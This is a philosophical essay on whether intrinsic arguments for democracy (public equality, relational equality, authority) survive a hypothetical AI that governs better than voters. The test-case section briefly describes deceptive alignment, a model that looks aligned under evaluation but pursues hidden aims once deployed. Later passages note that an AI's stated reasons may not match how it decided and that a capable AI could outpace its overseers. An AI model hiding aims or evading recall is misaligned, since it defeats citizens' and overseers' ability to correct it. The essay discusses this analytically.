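# Intrinsic justifications of democracy, and whether they hold if AI would govern better

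## Two kinds of reason for democracy, and the test a better-judging AI sets

Intrinsic justifications of democracy hold that democracy is worth having apart from how good its decisions are. Some philosophers argue that giving each person a vote lets people who disagree treat one another as equals. Others appeal to self-respect, to freedom from masters, or to a people's claim to run its own affairs. Instrumental justifications hold that democracies get better results than other systems, such as better laws or fewer disasters, and they fail if that is untrue.

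Plato argued that democracy governs badly because it hands decisions to people who lack the skill to make them, and he proposed rule by philosopher-kings instead. AI gives his challenge a new form. If an AI consistently recommended better policies than voters choose, the instrumental case would favour the AI, and any remaining case for democracy would have to be intrinsic. Giving AI political power already has some popular support. In *The Perfect Politician*, the political philosopher Theodore Lechterman cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans favoured replacing at least some politicians with AI. The figure was 31% in Britain and above 75% in China.

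### Democracy and its justifications

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Democracy*, defines democracy as collective decision-making in which the participants are in some way equal at an essential stage. "Collective" means that the decisions bind every member of the group, including those who lost the vote. The equality may be minimal, such as one vote each in an election between candidates, or it may extend to the debate and coalition-building before the vote. Because equality is required only at an essential stage, a representative system counts as democratic if voters are equals when they choose who governs, even though a minister has far more power than a voter the rest of the time. This leaves room for experts, agencies and perhaps software at other stages. The definition doesn't settle whether a family, a firm or a state ought to be democratic.

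One instrumental argument, from John Stuart Mill, is that rulers who share power with everyone must attend to everyone's interests. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. The Marquis de Condorcet gave a mathematical argument in 1785. If *n* voters choose between two options, vote sincerely and independently, and each have a probability *p* greater than ½ of picking the right one, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as *n* grows. With 10,000 voters and *p* = 0.51, the binomial formula gives a chance of about 97.7%, not the 99.97% printed in the Encyclopedia. Critics answer that real voters influence one another and share biases, so their errors do not cancel. If Condorcet's conditions did hold, no AI could beat a large electorate by much, so anyone who supposes that an AI would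 judge much better must also suppose that at least one of those conditions fails.

Intrinsic arguments for democracy are based on the method itself. When people who must live under one law disagree about it, an equal vote gives nobody's opinion an advantage, and that seems fair whatever the result. But a coin toss is also fair, and few people would use one to settle the tax code. The philosopher David Estlund therefore takes a mixed view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that democratic procedures have authority because they do better than chance and make better decisions than any other system that all reasonable citizens could accept.

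Mill and Rousseau thought that taking part in politics makes people more independent and more attentive to others. The Encyclopedia classes this as an instrumental argument, since better character is an effect of democracy. But the effect does not depend on the quality of the laws, and an AI that wrote better laws would not produce it. For a comparison with AI, the useful distinction is between reasons that depend on the quality of decisions and reasons that do not, and benefits to character then count as intrinsic.

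### Having a democracy, enforcing its decisions, obeying them

Suppose a parliament passes a fuel tax that a lorry driver voted against. Justification concerns why the country should have an elected parliament rather than a council of economists. Legitimacy is the moral permissibility of imposing and enforcing a political decision, for example by fining the driver if she does not pay. Authority is the power of a decision to create a duty to comply, even in those who disagree with it. If the tax has authority, the driver does wrong by evading it, even when nobody will catch her. Some philosophers use "legitimate authority" for something stronger, a right to rule to which citizens owe obedience. Justification does not guarantee authority, so one can consistently think democracy better than every rival and deny that anyone has a duty to obey it.

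An AI's superior judgement is plainly some reason to let it set the fuel tax, but much less plainly a reason why the driver must obey. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), Estlund discusses the human version of this problem: epistocracy, or rule by those more likely to decide correctly. His main target is Mill's scheme to give educated citizens extra votes. According to a summary of Estlund's analysis on the philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, the usual argument for epistocracy rests on three claims: some political questions have correct answers, some citizens know more of those answers than others, and greater knowledge justifies political power over people who know less. Estlund accepts the first two claims but rejects the third, asking in Cato Unbound (2006), "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from knowledge to a right to rule the expert/boss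 fallacy.

The inference lacks a premise, which a defender of AI rule can try to supply, most obviously from Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) summarises this as the view that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people comply with reasons that already apply to them, and that they need only be able to assess its record, not understand its reasoning. The driver presumably has reason to pay her share towards the roads. If she would do that more reliably by obeying the AI than by following her own opinion, Raz's premise gives the AI a claim to her obedience. Estlund's objection therefore shows that competence is not enough by itself, but leaves open whether a further premise could connect it to authority.

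### Reasons that count and reasons that settle

A promise to meet a friend for lunch is a reason to go, but it can be outweighed if a neighbour needs driving to hospital. Philosophers call a reason *pro tanto* when it has real weight but can be outweighed by other reasons. An intrinsic justification of democracy could be sound and still give only a pro tanto reason for democracy.

Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, compares democracy with the right to run one's own life. Adults' claim to that right does not rest on their being good at living, but the right does have a limit that concerns competence. Parents may overrule a small child because the child falls below some threshold of competence and the interference averts serious mistakes. Both conditions are necessary, so a cleverer neighbour may not take over a competent adult's affairs merely because he would manage them better.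 Estlund asks whether a right to equal political power has a similar limit, so that a bad enough electorate and a good enough alternative would together override it.

If it has, someone could accept every intrinsic argument for democracy and still conclude that AI should govern. Pure instrumentalists, who think that only results can justify a distribution of power, reach that conclusion without any threshold, but for everyone else the size of the loss matters. An intrinsic argument might also fail without being outweighed, if the value it appeals to would survive under AI rule. Lechterman suspects that this is true of social equality.

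### The test case

Suppose an AI recommends policy in every area of government. Its recommendations are better than voters' choices, judged by standards that citizens themselves accept on reflection, such as fewer children in poverty, fewer innocent people in prison and sounder public finances. The advantage is large and holds across decades and kinds of problem. Citizens have good evidence of it, because they saw the recommendations in advance and can compare the results when governments followed them with the results when governments did not.

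Judging the AI by citizens' own standards means that it doesn't count as better merely because it or its makers prefer different ends. One could object that Lechterman's "algocrat", an imaginary AI sovereign that has read everything in digital form and governs by its own judgements about justice, is better only in that sense. The condition is demanding because, where citizens still rank liberty and security differently after reflection, the AI's policies can be better only by the standards they share. The size and duration of the AI's advantage matter because voters could reasonably wait out a small or passing one.

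The condition about evidence addresses Estlund's reply to Mill. Estlund argued that political power must be justifiable in terms that no one could reasonably object to, and that citizens can reasonably doubt whether the educated would rule better, since the educated may share biases that cancel the benefits of their schooling. Decades of public results would greatly weaken a similar doubt about an AI. It is disputable whether citizens could ever have such evidence. Rost thinks that a radically more capable system would threaten their ability to assess even its performance. The test case assumes that they can assess its performance, but leaves open whether they understand how it reasons.

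The case also assumes away dangers that would dominate any real decision. Whoever owned or ran the system might misuse it. It might make mistakes because its data were biased or someone had hacked it. It might also have hidden aims. AI safety researchers use the term "deceptive alignment" for a model that appears to share its designers' goals during evaluation but pursues others once in use. A good track record does not rule this out, because a system with hidden aims could build up the same record as one without them. The case must therefore assume separately that the system has no hidden aims.

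Philosophers set these dangers aside because they concern results. If a democrat objects only that the AI might be hacked, the objection lapses once the security is good enough, and it leaves open whether democracy matters for its own sake. Estlund treats human rulers in the same way. In 2003 he supposed that the wise would do what they thought best for the polity, which removes bad motives from the picture. In the later paper he supposes, for the sake of argument, that some people would rule better, in order to ask how weighty the requirement of democracy is and on what grounds. But an argument that AI rule would be acceptable if it were safe and honest gives nobody a reason to accept an AI whose safety and honesty are in doubt.

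### Four arrangements and the gap between them

"Government by AI" covers arrangements that leave very different powers to citizens.

| Arrangement | What the AI does | What citizens can do |
|---|---|---|
| AI adviser | Recommends policy | Decide for themselves, directly or through representatives |
| AI-drafted policy under editorial control | Writes the policy | Contest, amend or reject what they did not write |
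| AI delegate | Makes binding decisions within a mandate | Change or withdraw the mandate |
| AI rule | Makes binding decisions | Nothing that would recall it |

An AI could have four different degrees of power over a national health budget. An AI adviser tells the minister which screening programmes would save the most lives, but she can decide otherwise. Under editorial control, the AI writes the entire budget, and parliament can strike out parts of it, such as the chapter on rural hospitals. An AI delegate sets a binding budget, much as an independent central bank sets interest rates, within a mandate that parliament can rewrite or revoke. Under AI rule, the budget is also binding, but no one can take the power back.

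Existing proposals fall at different points on this scale. Lechterman recalls a chatbot, Alisa, that challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018. A bot that won such an election and served a fixed term would be a delegate if voters could remove it at the next election. The physicist César Hidalgo proposes giving every citizen a personal bot, trained on that citizen's views, that would negotiate legislation with everyone else's bots. These bots would also be delegates if citizens could still correct or withdraw them. Lechterman's algocrat would be an AI ruler if citizens could not remove it.

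An AI is a delegate if citizens can recall it and a ruler if they can't, regardless of how much it decides. A delegate might therefore handle nearly all legislation, while a ruler might control only the water supply. A legal right of recall isn't enough, because citizens must be able to use it in practice. Rost points out that delegation to central banks and regulators works because legislatures can monitor them and revoke their powers, whereas a far more capable AI might understand its overseers much better than they understood it. If citizens could never tell when to recall such an AI, it would be close to a ruler even if it were called a delegate.

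The outcome gap is the difference in quality between what AI rule would deliver and what democracy delivers. Part of it closes as soon as a democracy takes advice from the same AI. The rest, the residual gap, arises when voters or their representatives reject good advice or carry it out badly. Only this residual gap is a loss from leaving the decision with them.

The idea that AI would govern much better than people, and continue to do so, is still a supposition, though AI forecasting lends it some support. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the best human forecasters on its benchmark of real-world questions. Good Judgment, in *Not So Fast*, objected that the human forecasts date from 2024. It has a stake in the matter,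 but the Institute concedes that the comparison grows less reliable with time. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested forecasts closer to policy. She gave models the registered plans for studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked them to predict results that came out after the models' knowledge ended. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations on 862 questions from 21 papers, against 0.082 for a guess based on the average effect in the other papers. The model clearly beat this crude rule, but it was not compared with a ministry or an electorate, and well-documented studies may be the easiest to predict. Governments also need to know what would happen under each policy they could choose. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that experts at the Institute still thought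 AI worse than top human forecasters at such conditional questions. Evidence about governing itself is thinner. *GPS-Bench* (2026) notes that researchers usually judge AI simulations of policy by their plausibility and not by what actually happened. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had four models divide up social budgets for Spain and Germany and compared their choices with the real budgets, which shows the models' priorities but not what their budgets would achieve.

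## Public equality: being able to see that one is treated as an equal

The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that democracy matters because it lets people see that their society treats them as equals, even when it adopts policies they think wrong. He has since defended the argument against several critics. It is a good argument to consider first in the case of AI rule, because it depends on facts about human judgement that might not be true of an AI, chiefly that people favour their own interests.

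### The argument

*Public Equality, Democracy and Justice* (Mladenović 2015) traces the theory back to Christiano's claim that all human beings have the same moral status because they can recognise, appreciate and create things of value. In condensed form, the argument from this claim to democracy runs as follows.

1. Every person's interests matter equally, so justice requires institutions to advance them equally.
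2. People who live under one state usually share a "common world". Nearly all the basic interests of each depend on how that world is arranged, so they have roughly equal stakes in it and need common rules.
3. People live in different circumstances, disagree about justice, make mistakes, and tend to be biased towards their own interests.
4. Each person therefore has an interest in correcting for other people's bias, in being at home in the social world, and in having others recognise her as an equal.
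5. These interests suffer unless people can see that institutions treat them as equals. Justice therefore requires public equality.
6. People cannot see this in laws and policies, because they disagree about which laws treat everyone equally. They can see it in a procedure that gives each of them an equal say.
7. So when people who disagree must make decisions that bind them all, justice requires that each have an equal say.

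Public equality is distinctive in requiring that people be able to see that they are treated as equals. Christiano illustrates this with a debtor who pays on the agreed day by putting the money into the creditor's account, but doesn't tell him. The creditor has had so many transactions that day that he cannot tell whether the money came. The debtor has done what he owed, but something is missing that handing over the cash in person would have provided. In Mladenović's example about institutions, a court secretly convicts a man of an offence that he committed but cannot remember, and never shows him the evidence. The verdict is correct, but he has no way to know that the court treated him fairly. The requirement is fairly weak, since people need only be able in principle to see that institutions treat them as equals.

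Correcting for bias is the most practical of the three interests. People judge from limited experience, and their ideas of the common good tend to favour people like themselves, so anyone without a say can expect others to overlook her. Being at home in the world means living among institutions that make sense to one. *The Limits of Democratic Authority* (Ten 2011) describes it as a sense of fit, connection and meaning in the larger society, and not only in associations one has chosen. The third interest, recognition, is in having one's fellow citizens acknowledge one's equal standing.

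The argument depends mostly on the claim that only an equal say lets citizens see that they are treated as equals. In the fuel tax example, one citizen thinks it fair that drivers pay for the roads they use, while another thinks the tax burdens villagers who have no buses. Neither can prove from the tax itself that the state gave everyone's interests equal weight, but both can see that each of them had one vote. Christiano, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, says the ultimate question about institutions is "who has the authority to judge?"

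Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, insists that this value is intrinsic, because deciding with an equal say is itself a way of treating people publicly as equals rather than a means to that end. But people need public equality because of the three interests, so it matters a good deal whether anything other than an equal say could serve them.

### The duty to obey and where it ends

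As Ten explains the theory, publicly treating others as equals is the most important duty of equality, so it takes priority over acting on one's own view of what equality requires. A lorry driver who evades the fuel tax because she thinks it unjust gives her own judgement more weight than her fellow citizens'. She has a duty to pay even if she is right about the tax, because the duty comes from how parliament made the law, not from what the law requires.

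The duty ends where the assembly itself violates public equality. If a parliament takes the vote from some sane adults, or suspends some citizens' basic liberal rights, such as freedom of conscience, expression or association, the law that does so has no authority, though the parliament's other laws keep theirs. People also need the economic minimum to use their rights, but usually no single law takes it away. When an assembly leaves people below the minimum, its authority weakens in general, and Ten notes that Christiano gives the assembly a weaker claim on those people than on everyone else.

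Christiano also recognises a limit in the case of persistent minorities, groups of significant size that almost never get their way because society divides into blocs with few preferences in common. His clearest example is indigenous peoples, whose members have the same votes as everyone else but no real means of affecting the law. All three interests therefore suffer much as they would if the members could not vote. He proposes partial self-government or strong rights of consultation as remedies.

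In these cases, Christiano says, the violation removes the reason for the duty to obey instead of outweighing it. The political theorist Corey Brettschneider objected that a value which can vanish because of a bad decision looks instrumental. Christiano answered that something can be valuable for its own sake but only under certain conditions. Pleasure is usually good in itself, but one might think a sadist's pleasure has no value. He also argued against weighing with the example of a legislature that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. If every democratic decision had some weight of its own, it is hard to see how so small a wrong could outweigh it, yet the ban clearly should be overturned.

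### Experts, coin tosses and unjust results

Estlund (2009), in *On Christiano's The Constitution of Equality*, denies that unequal power has to signal unequal concern. If a state gave graduates extra votes because it thought they judged better, this would signal a view about their judgement, and the state could still aim to serve everyone's interests equally. Other citizens might doubt that the plan would work, but that is different from objecting that it is biased against them.

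In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, Christiano (2015) replies that citizens disagree about what makes someone politically competent, so any standard a state adopted would be partisan. Because people are so biased, citizens with fewer votes would have good reason to suspect that those with more had discounted their interests. He makes much the same reply to the instrumentalist Richard Arneson, who thinks that an autocracy could show its commitment to justice by governing justly. The reply is persuasive about graduates, whose interests differ from other people's, but it would be less persuasive about a ruler with no interests of its own.

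Estlund also points out that a coin toss gives everyone equal power over the result, because no one has any. Christiano holds that equality matters only for things worth having more of, so an egalitarian should want equal power at the highest possible level. Estlund thinks that someone can value equal power without valuing more power. Three friends who don't mind which film they see can toss a coin, and still insist on equal votes if they do vote. If he is right, equality alone cannot explain why citizens should have any political power, and it is no objection to AI rule, under which they would all have none.

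Ten's objection is about results. To deal with persistent minorities, Christiano's book adds that a group suffers injustice when its interests are satisfied below a certain threshold. Ten asks why the same protection shouldn't extend to other vulnerable groups, such as migrants, or criminals whom a misinformed public punishes far too harshly. These groups may suffer more than a persistent minority does. If the threshold covers them too, many more unjust results can weaken democratic authority, and Christiano can no longer keep the value of the procedure separate from the quality of its results.

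Christiano replied that a persistent minority lacks the means to affect the law, which is a fault in the procedure. Other injustices, he argued, even major ones, leave authority intact unless they amount to public inequality. Here he asks that every significant group have a minimum of input. That fits his theory better than a minimum of results, but it leaves the threshold in the book with little support.

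Mladenović raises two problems. The first is that people can advance equality in private dealings without being open about it. Someone who thinks justice requires giving most of one's spare income to the very poor might publicly recommend giving only 10%, because asking for more would put people off. Christiano conceded that public equality applies mainly to institutions, where people deal with strangers.

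The other problem, which matters more for AI, is that Christiano's description of democracy as the unique public realisation of equality is ambiguous. It could mean that no other way of deciding together publicly treats people as equals, or that nothing else publicly advances their interests equally. The second claim is much bolder and invites counterexamples. Christiano accepted the narrower reading. A supporter of AI rule can accept it too, and ask why people need to decide together if an AI can be seen to advance their interests equally.

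### Which interests survive an audit

Suppose citizens can audit whether an AI ruler shows them equal concern. Auditors from every party give it the same case with some details changed, such as a hospital closure in a rich town and then in a poor one, and confirm that it gives the residents' interests the same weight each time.

Much of Christiano's argument would still stand. Everyone's interests would matter equally, and citizens would still have roughly equal stakes in a shared world and disagree about justice. But the claim about bias would change, because an AI with no interests of its own has none to favour, and auditors could check whether it favoured its makers. Estlund's objection is therefore stronger here than it was for graduates. The AI also belongs to no social class, and in the test case its claim to competence rests on decades of results, judged by standards that citizens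 share.

Christiano could refuse to consider such a case. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks that any process that doesn't give people an equal say will set back their interests. He admits that this is an empirical claim, but thinks it rests on such deep features of human nature and society that philosophers need not worry much about worlds without them. An unbiased AI ruler would lack one of those features, so if anyone built one, his claim would need a new defence.

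The interest in correcting for bias would no longer require an equal say over every decision. Citizens would still need to be heard, and more than once, but they could be heard without having a vote. Christiano observes that women who were intimidated by sexual talk in offices may for a long time have had no clear idea of its effect, and that it took decades to work out the concept of sexual harassment. An AI that relied on the interests people already reported could have missed the problem.

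Citizens would need the power to act on an audit. If auditors found that the AI had begun to give less weight to rural patients, citizens under AI rule could not correct it. If only some citizens could order a correction, everyone else would be exposed to the bias of those few, so all citizens would need equal power to correct the AI. This is a reason to prefer an AI delegate, which citizens could correct, to AI rule. The argument would fail only if citizens could be certain that no bias would ever appear.

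Being at home in the world could mean living under institutions that make sense to people, or having helped to shape them. An AI might be better than a majority at providing institutions that make sense to people, especially to a persistent minority, whose language and customs it could accommodate without needing anyone's votes. It could not give people a part in shaping those institutions, but a single vote in a country of fifty million gives them only a very small part. The interest in shaping the social world seems to support real influence for every sizeable group more clearly than it supports an exactly equal say for every person.

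It is harder to tell whether AI rule would deny citizens recognition as equals. A woman who cannot vote when her brother can has reason to think that others rank her below him. Under AI rule her brother can't vote either, so that reason disappears. Citizens might even regard the arrangement as a joint admission that they all judge worse than the AI. But Christiano thinks that people have an interest in having their judgements respected when they disagree, and citizens show this respect by letting one another's judgements count. If an AI set everyone's judgement aside, citizens would no longer show one another that respect, even though nobody in particular would be insulted.

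Christiano's argument holds in the AI case only if recognition means having one's judgement count. An equal say is then part of what people want, and no audit can replace it. If recognition means only that no citizen ranks above another, equal rights and a secure economic minimum might be enough to provide it.

### Counting votes and checking a model's reasoning

In one respect, voting is very easy to see. Everyone knows the rule of one vote each, observers from rival parties can watch the count, and checking the count takes only addition. This is also true when ballots are secret. Mladenović cites the political theorist Jon Elster's remark that a public voting process makes a secret vote possible.

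Equal votes are only part of an equal say, though. Christiano also requires equal opportunities to take part in public debate and, more controversially, equal resources for bargaining. These are harder to observe than equal votes. A voter can see that her ballot counts the same as a billionaire's without knowing how much more influence he has on policy.

A model's reasoning is harder to inspect than a vote count. An AI could publish its reasons for every decision, but those reasons might not describe how it actually reached the decision, and most citizens could not check this and would have to trust auditors. Christiano cannot simply reject such trust, because he allows it in a democracy. On his account, citizens choose society's aims and experts look for the means. After criticism from Prijić-Samaržija, he accepted that citizens need reasonable confidence that the experts are pursuing those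 aims. Citizens can have this confidence without sharing the experts' knowledge, because rival parties and specialists in overlapping fields have reason to speak up when something is badly wrong. Competing teams of AI auditors might give citizens the same kind of confidence.

But auditors could not settle what to measure. Suppose the AI closes a rural hospital and spends the money on a children's ward in the city. It may have treated everyone equally if the auditors count years of life saved, but it may have been unfair to the older villagers if they count each life the same regardless of age. Even if engineers made the AI's reasoning public and easy to follow, the villagers could still dispute that it had treated them as equals, because people would still disagree about justice. Christiano leaves the choice of aims to citizens because, he says, modern societies have no publicly acceptable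 standard of moral expertise.

Some standards are less controversial. Christiano thinks people can publicly judge whether a government respects liberal rights and keeps everyone above the economic minimum. An audit could therefore show that an AI ruler had met those two demands of public equality, but not that it had ranked citizens' shared aims correctly when those aims conflict.

Systems that use AI to summarise public opinion face a similar difficulty. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, discuss platforms such as Polis, where participants rate one another's statements, and newer systems in which a language model writes the summary. They hold that individuals must "be and feel seen" to consent to power. But the designers of every such system must decide what counts as representative. Polis and similar platforms favour statements endorsed by people with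 little else in common. A demand made only by an indigenous minority would therefore score badly, however strongly its members felt, and they might not find their views in the result at all. Revel and Pénigaud want designers to make these choices explicit so that people can assess them, and recommend treating the summaries as guidance, not as binding decisions.

### Whether a large outcome gap could breach the limits

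Under Christiano's limits on democratic authority, a democracy's laws bind people if it leaves everyone free and above the economic minimum, even if AI rule would make all of them twice as rich. A large gap in outcomes undercuts that authority only to the extent that it includes the specific wrongs that breach those limits.

Some of the outcome gap could easily count against democracy. Child poverty is one of the standards in the test case, and a democracy that leaves families below the economic minimum already has weaker authority. Good advice from the AI could weaken it further. In explaining why violations of core rights defeat democratic authority, Christiano describes an assembly that knowingly passes laws that violate them. The same reasoning seems to apply naturally to the economic minimum. A parliament that doesn't know how to end destitution has failed at something difficult, but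 one that rejects the AI's plan without offering another, despite decades of evidence that such plans work, knowingly leaves people destitute. If Ten is right that the threshold for results should cover every vulnerable group, even more of the gap would count against democracy, including harsh sentences that the AI would have avoided.

An AI does not gain authority just because a parliament loses it. Christiano also requires good reason to think that a non-democratic institution would violate public equality much less than the democracy does. He doubts that authoritarian states can meet this test, since studies find that robust democracies protect basic rights better. He also thinks that giving power to an even smaller minority is not a reliable way to protect people from a majority. Neither point settles the AI case, because the studies compared human governments and an AI without interests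 is not a smaller minority. AI rule would have more difficulty meeting his other condition, that democracy loses its authority altogether only if the violations are severe, widespread and unavoidable. The violations are avoidable as long as citizens can elect a government that follows the AI's advice.

It is also unclear whether a parliament could solve the problem by voting to hand over power permanently. Such a law would disenfranchise everyone, including future citizens who never voted on it, and disenfranchisement is the clearest case in which Christiano says a democratic decision has no authority. But his examples are laws that exclude only some people, so a defender of the handover could reply that excluding everyone is not unequal treatment.

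Christiano's view of courts suggests a more modest role for AI. He thinks judges may strike down legislation if they can reliably both catch violations of public equality and let other laws pass. An AI that met both conditions could have the same narrow veto. He adds that something is lost even when a court rightly overturns a law, because it would have been better if the assembly had made the just decision itself.

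Christiano's own view of inequality offers a more direct argument for AI rule if AI would produce much better outcomes. *How the Principle of Public Equality Introduces Substance in Democratic Proceduralism* (Cerovac 2015) illustrates this view with two people's levels of well-being. Christiano would most like both to have 5. If that is impossible, he prefers 3 for one and 7 for the other to 2 for each, because both are better off, although he still considers the unequal result unjust. He similarly defends representative democracy, even though direct democracy would be more equal, because everyone gains from a division of labour between voters and legislators. Cerovac takes this gain to be in well-being and concludes that results already help to justify democracy within Christiano's theory. On that reading, if AI rule clearly made everyone much better off, Christiano's principle would give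 people a reason to surrender their equal say.

Christiano rejects this reading. He means a gain in political power, because direct democracy would be so ineffective that even the least powerful citizen has more control over society through representatives. If only gains in control can justify departing from equality, no amount of prosperity can compensate for losing the vote, and AI rule is unjustified because it leaves citizens with no control. An AI adviser or delegate might be justified if it carried out voters' aims better than ministries do, since every citizen would then have more control than she has now.

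## Relational equality: unequal political power as subordination

Relational egalitarians are concerned with how citizens stand to one another, while Christiano's argument concerns what citizens can see about how their institutions treat them. Relational equality is a condition in which no one stands above or below another in power, authority or status. Subordination means standing below another in any of these ways in a lasting relation. Relational egalitarians hold that if one group makes the laws and everyone else has to live under them, everyone else stands below that group, even if the laws are excellent and everyone can see that they are.

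The idea became prominent in a debate about economic justice. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson criticised egalitarians who thought that justice mainly meant compensating people for bad luck. In her view, the point of equality is to end oppression and build a society whose members can deal with one another as equals. Money still matters on this view, because someone who can't afford to leave a job or a marriage is at another person's mercy. Anderson wrote about the value of democracy in a 2009 essay. Ingham (2021), in *Representative Democracy and Social Equality*, counts her among the philosophers who defend democracy as part of a society of equals, one that has citizens rather than rulers and subjects.

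### Kolodny's claim against inferiority

The philosopher Niko Kolodny built a theory of democracy on this idea in two papers. *Rule Over None I* criticizes the usual justifications of democracy. *Rule Over None II* (Kolodny 2014) traces the value of democracy to a concern "not to have anyone else above—or, for that matter, below—one". The following account of his reasoning draws partly on the political theorists Landa and Pevnick's summary of arguments of this type in *What Role Can Equality Play in the Justification of Representative Democracy?*.

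1. Each person has a claim not to stand below anyone else in the society where she lives.
2. People stand below others if they have less power or authority over the long run, or if others' race, family or wealth regularly attracts more deference and service than theirs.
3. Political decisions bind everyone, so people with more opportunity to influence them have more power and authority than the rest.
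4. If everyone has an equal opportunity to influence these decisions, the decisions put nobody below anyone else.
5. Only democracy gives everyone that opportunity.
6. There is therefore a reason to have a democracy, whatever the quality of its decisions.

Equal opportunity is necessary for social equality but does not guarantee it. As Landa and Pevnick note, people with equal influence could still vote for a caste system.

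The argument depends mostly on its first premise, the claim against inferiority. In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) argues that this claim also underlies the justification of the state, the rule of law, and common objections to paternalism and corruption. He thinks that neither freedom, on which libertarians such as Robert Nozick rely, nor John Rawls's concern with fair shares can explain all of these. A woman who hides her adult neighbour's cigarettes, for example, may well improve his health, but she has put herself above him.

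Kolodny measures influence by the chance that a person's vote will be decisive, assuming that every pattern of other people's votes is equally likely. If three people vote by majority, each has a chance of one half, because her vote decides the matter when the other two disagree. Because this measure ignores how people actually vote, a member of one of Christiano's persistent minorities, who loses every time, has as much influence as everyone else. Premise 4 implies that the minority is not below the majority on account of its votes, so any complaint it has must have another basis, such as the majority's low regard for it.

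Some inequalities of power do not make anyone inferior, and Kolodny gives the example of people who let a lawyer or an accountant make decisions for them. Other hierarchies could be milder because they lack some of the features that make political power serious. Ingham reports that Iñigo González-Ricoy and Jahel Queralt describe political power as pervasive, coercive, inescapable, monopolistic and final. A bakery manager has power over her staff only at work, they can resign, and a court can overrule her, whereas a king's subjects have none of these protections. Ingham objects that González-Ricoy and Queralt never explain why such features should affect anyone's status, or why the same features do not put elected politicians above voters.

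### From equality to a duty to obey

Someone could accept all of this as a reason to have a democracy and still see no duty to pay the fuel tax. Daniel Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (2014), tries to show that equality among citizens also gives them a duty to obey. On his account, a law with authority gives the lorry driver a reason to pay and requires her to set aside at least some of her reasons for not paying.

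Viehoff first rejects two simpler arguments. One is that evading the tax would be unfair because the driver would give her own judgement more weight than other people's. He answers that her reason for not paying is that the tax is unjust, not that she believes it is. If she is wrong about the tax, she has no such reason, so she is not giving her own judgement extra weight.

Viehoff also rejects Christiano's argument that obedience shows respect for fellow citizens' judgement. He thinks that people can respect one another's capacity for judgement by protecting free speech, private choices and even the right to vote, without treating one another's conclusions as binding. The driver can't respect the majority's judgement as correct either, since she thinks it mistaken. Appealing to autonomy doesn't help, because when majority decisions bind everyone, each person gains a tiny share of control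 over millions of other lives and loses a large share of control over her own. Viehoff accepts that respect for judgement may be a reason to have democratic institutions, but he denies that it explains why anyone must obey them.

Viehoff's own argument starts from friendship and marriage. Equal concern does not make two people equals, since a parent and a young child may care equally about each other's interests. Equal rights are not enough either. Suppose a wife and husband have the same rights, but each feels free to threaten or bribe the other for the good of the family. If she has much more money, she will end up making most of the decisions. Equals also need roughly equal power over their life together, and a commitment to keeping it equal, which he calls nonsubjection. The richer spouse may keep her money, but she must not use it to get her way.

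Citizens likewise need common rules about property and taxes, and they disagree about which rules are best. Viehoff thinks the need to coordinate is not always enough to create a duty to obey. Suppose the lorry driver is right that the fuel tax would be fairer if it exempted her, and a friendly inspector is willing to overlook her return. The two of them could create the fairer scheme themselves, and the tax would work as before for everyone else. If only the quality of the scheme mattered, she would have no reason to pay. But by not paying, she would be using a power that other drivers lack to settle a common question.

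If citizens refuse to use such powers and still disagree, they need another way to decide which rules to act on. They can use a procedure that gives them all equal power and treat its result as binding. According to Viehoff, this is why the driver should pay even if she knows more about transport than parliament does. By obeying, she helps to settle the matter without anyone ruling over anyone else.

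A very unequal procedure cannot create the duty, though a flawed democracy keeps some authority if obeying it brings citizens closer to equality than acting on their own views would. The duty can also fail if a procedure is so likely to produce bad decisions that the gain in equality does not justify obeying it. Viehoff argues that citizens should judge this by asking what general rule about disobedience would be justified, rather than by weighing each law separately, because someone who threatens to disobey whenever parliament displeases her is already exerting power over the rest. The duty also weakens if people vote purely for their own benefit, since a relationship among equals has its special value only when they care about one another's interests.

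This account requires that no citizen have more say than another, but not that any citizen have a say at all. Viehoff accepts that a coin toss could have authority, and so could an impartial arbitrator from outside the relationship, because her power over both parties does not put either of them above the other. He has other reasons to prefer democracy. It may make better decisions, which is an instrumental reason, and taking part in politics may be valuable in itself, which has nothing to do with equality.

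### A kind king, expert voters and a ruler drawn by lot

Suppose a king governs well, cares equally about all his subjects and never abuses his position. On Kolodny's view, his subjects are still below him, because he has great power over their lives and they have none over his decisions. Ingham agrees, but explains this by incentives: a person has high status if everyone knows that others have something to gain by pleasing her. Adults who indulge a child because he is charming do not give him high status, but they do if they indulge him because he is heir to the throne and they hope for favours later. Similarly, a lord may be his servant's friend and think the servant's interests as important as his own, but the servant still has reason to please him.

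A completely incorruptible king is a harder case for Ingham. If everyone knew that flattery could never move him, nobody would have a reason to flatter him, and on Ingham's account of status he might not be above his subjects. But Ingham also requires that something constrain the powerful, and nothing constrains this king except his own character. This requirement fits the relational view better, since the subjects' complaint is not about how the king behaves. It also means that incentives cannot fully explain what is wrong with his position.

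Extra votes for experts create a smaller inequality, though it can be larger than the number of votes suggests. Suppose four people vote by majority and one of them, a graduate, has two votes. On Kolodny's measure, her votes are decisive three times in four and each other person's vote one time in four, so she has three times as much influence with only twice as many votes. In a large electorate the ratio would fall to about two to one, but parties would still have more reason to court graduates than anyone else. According to Ingham, this puts graduates above other citizens even if the graduates vote conscientiously. Estlund points out that a state might give graduates extra votes while caring equally about everyone. That does not answer this objection, which is about the power graduates would have, not what the scheme would express.

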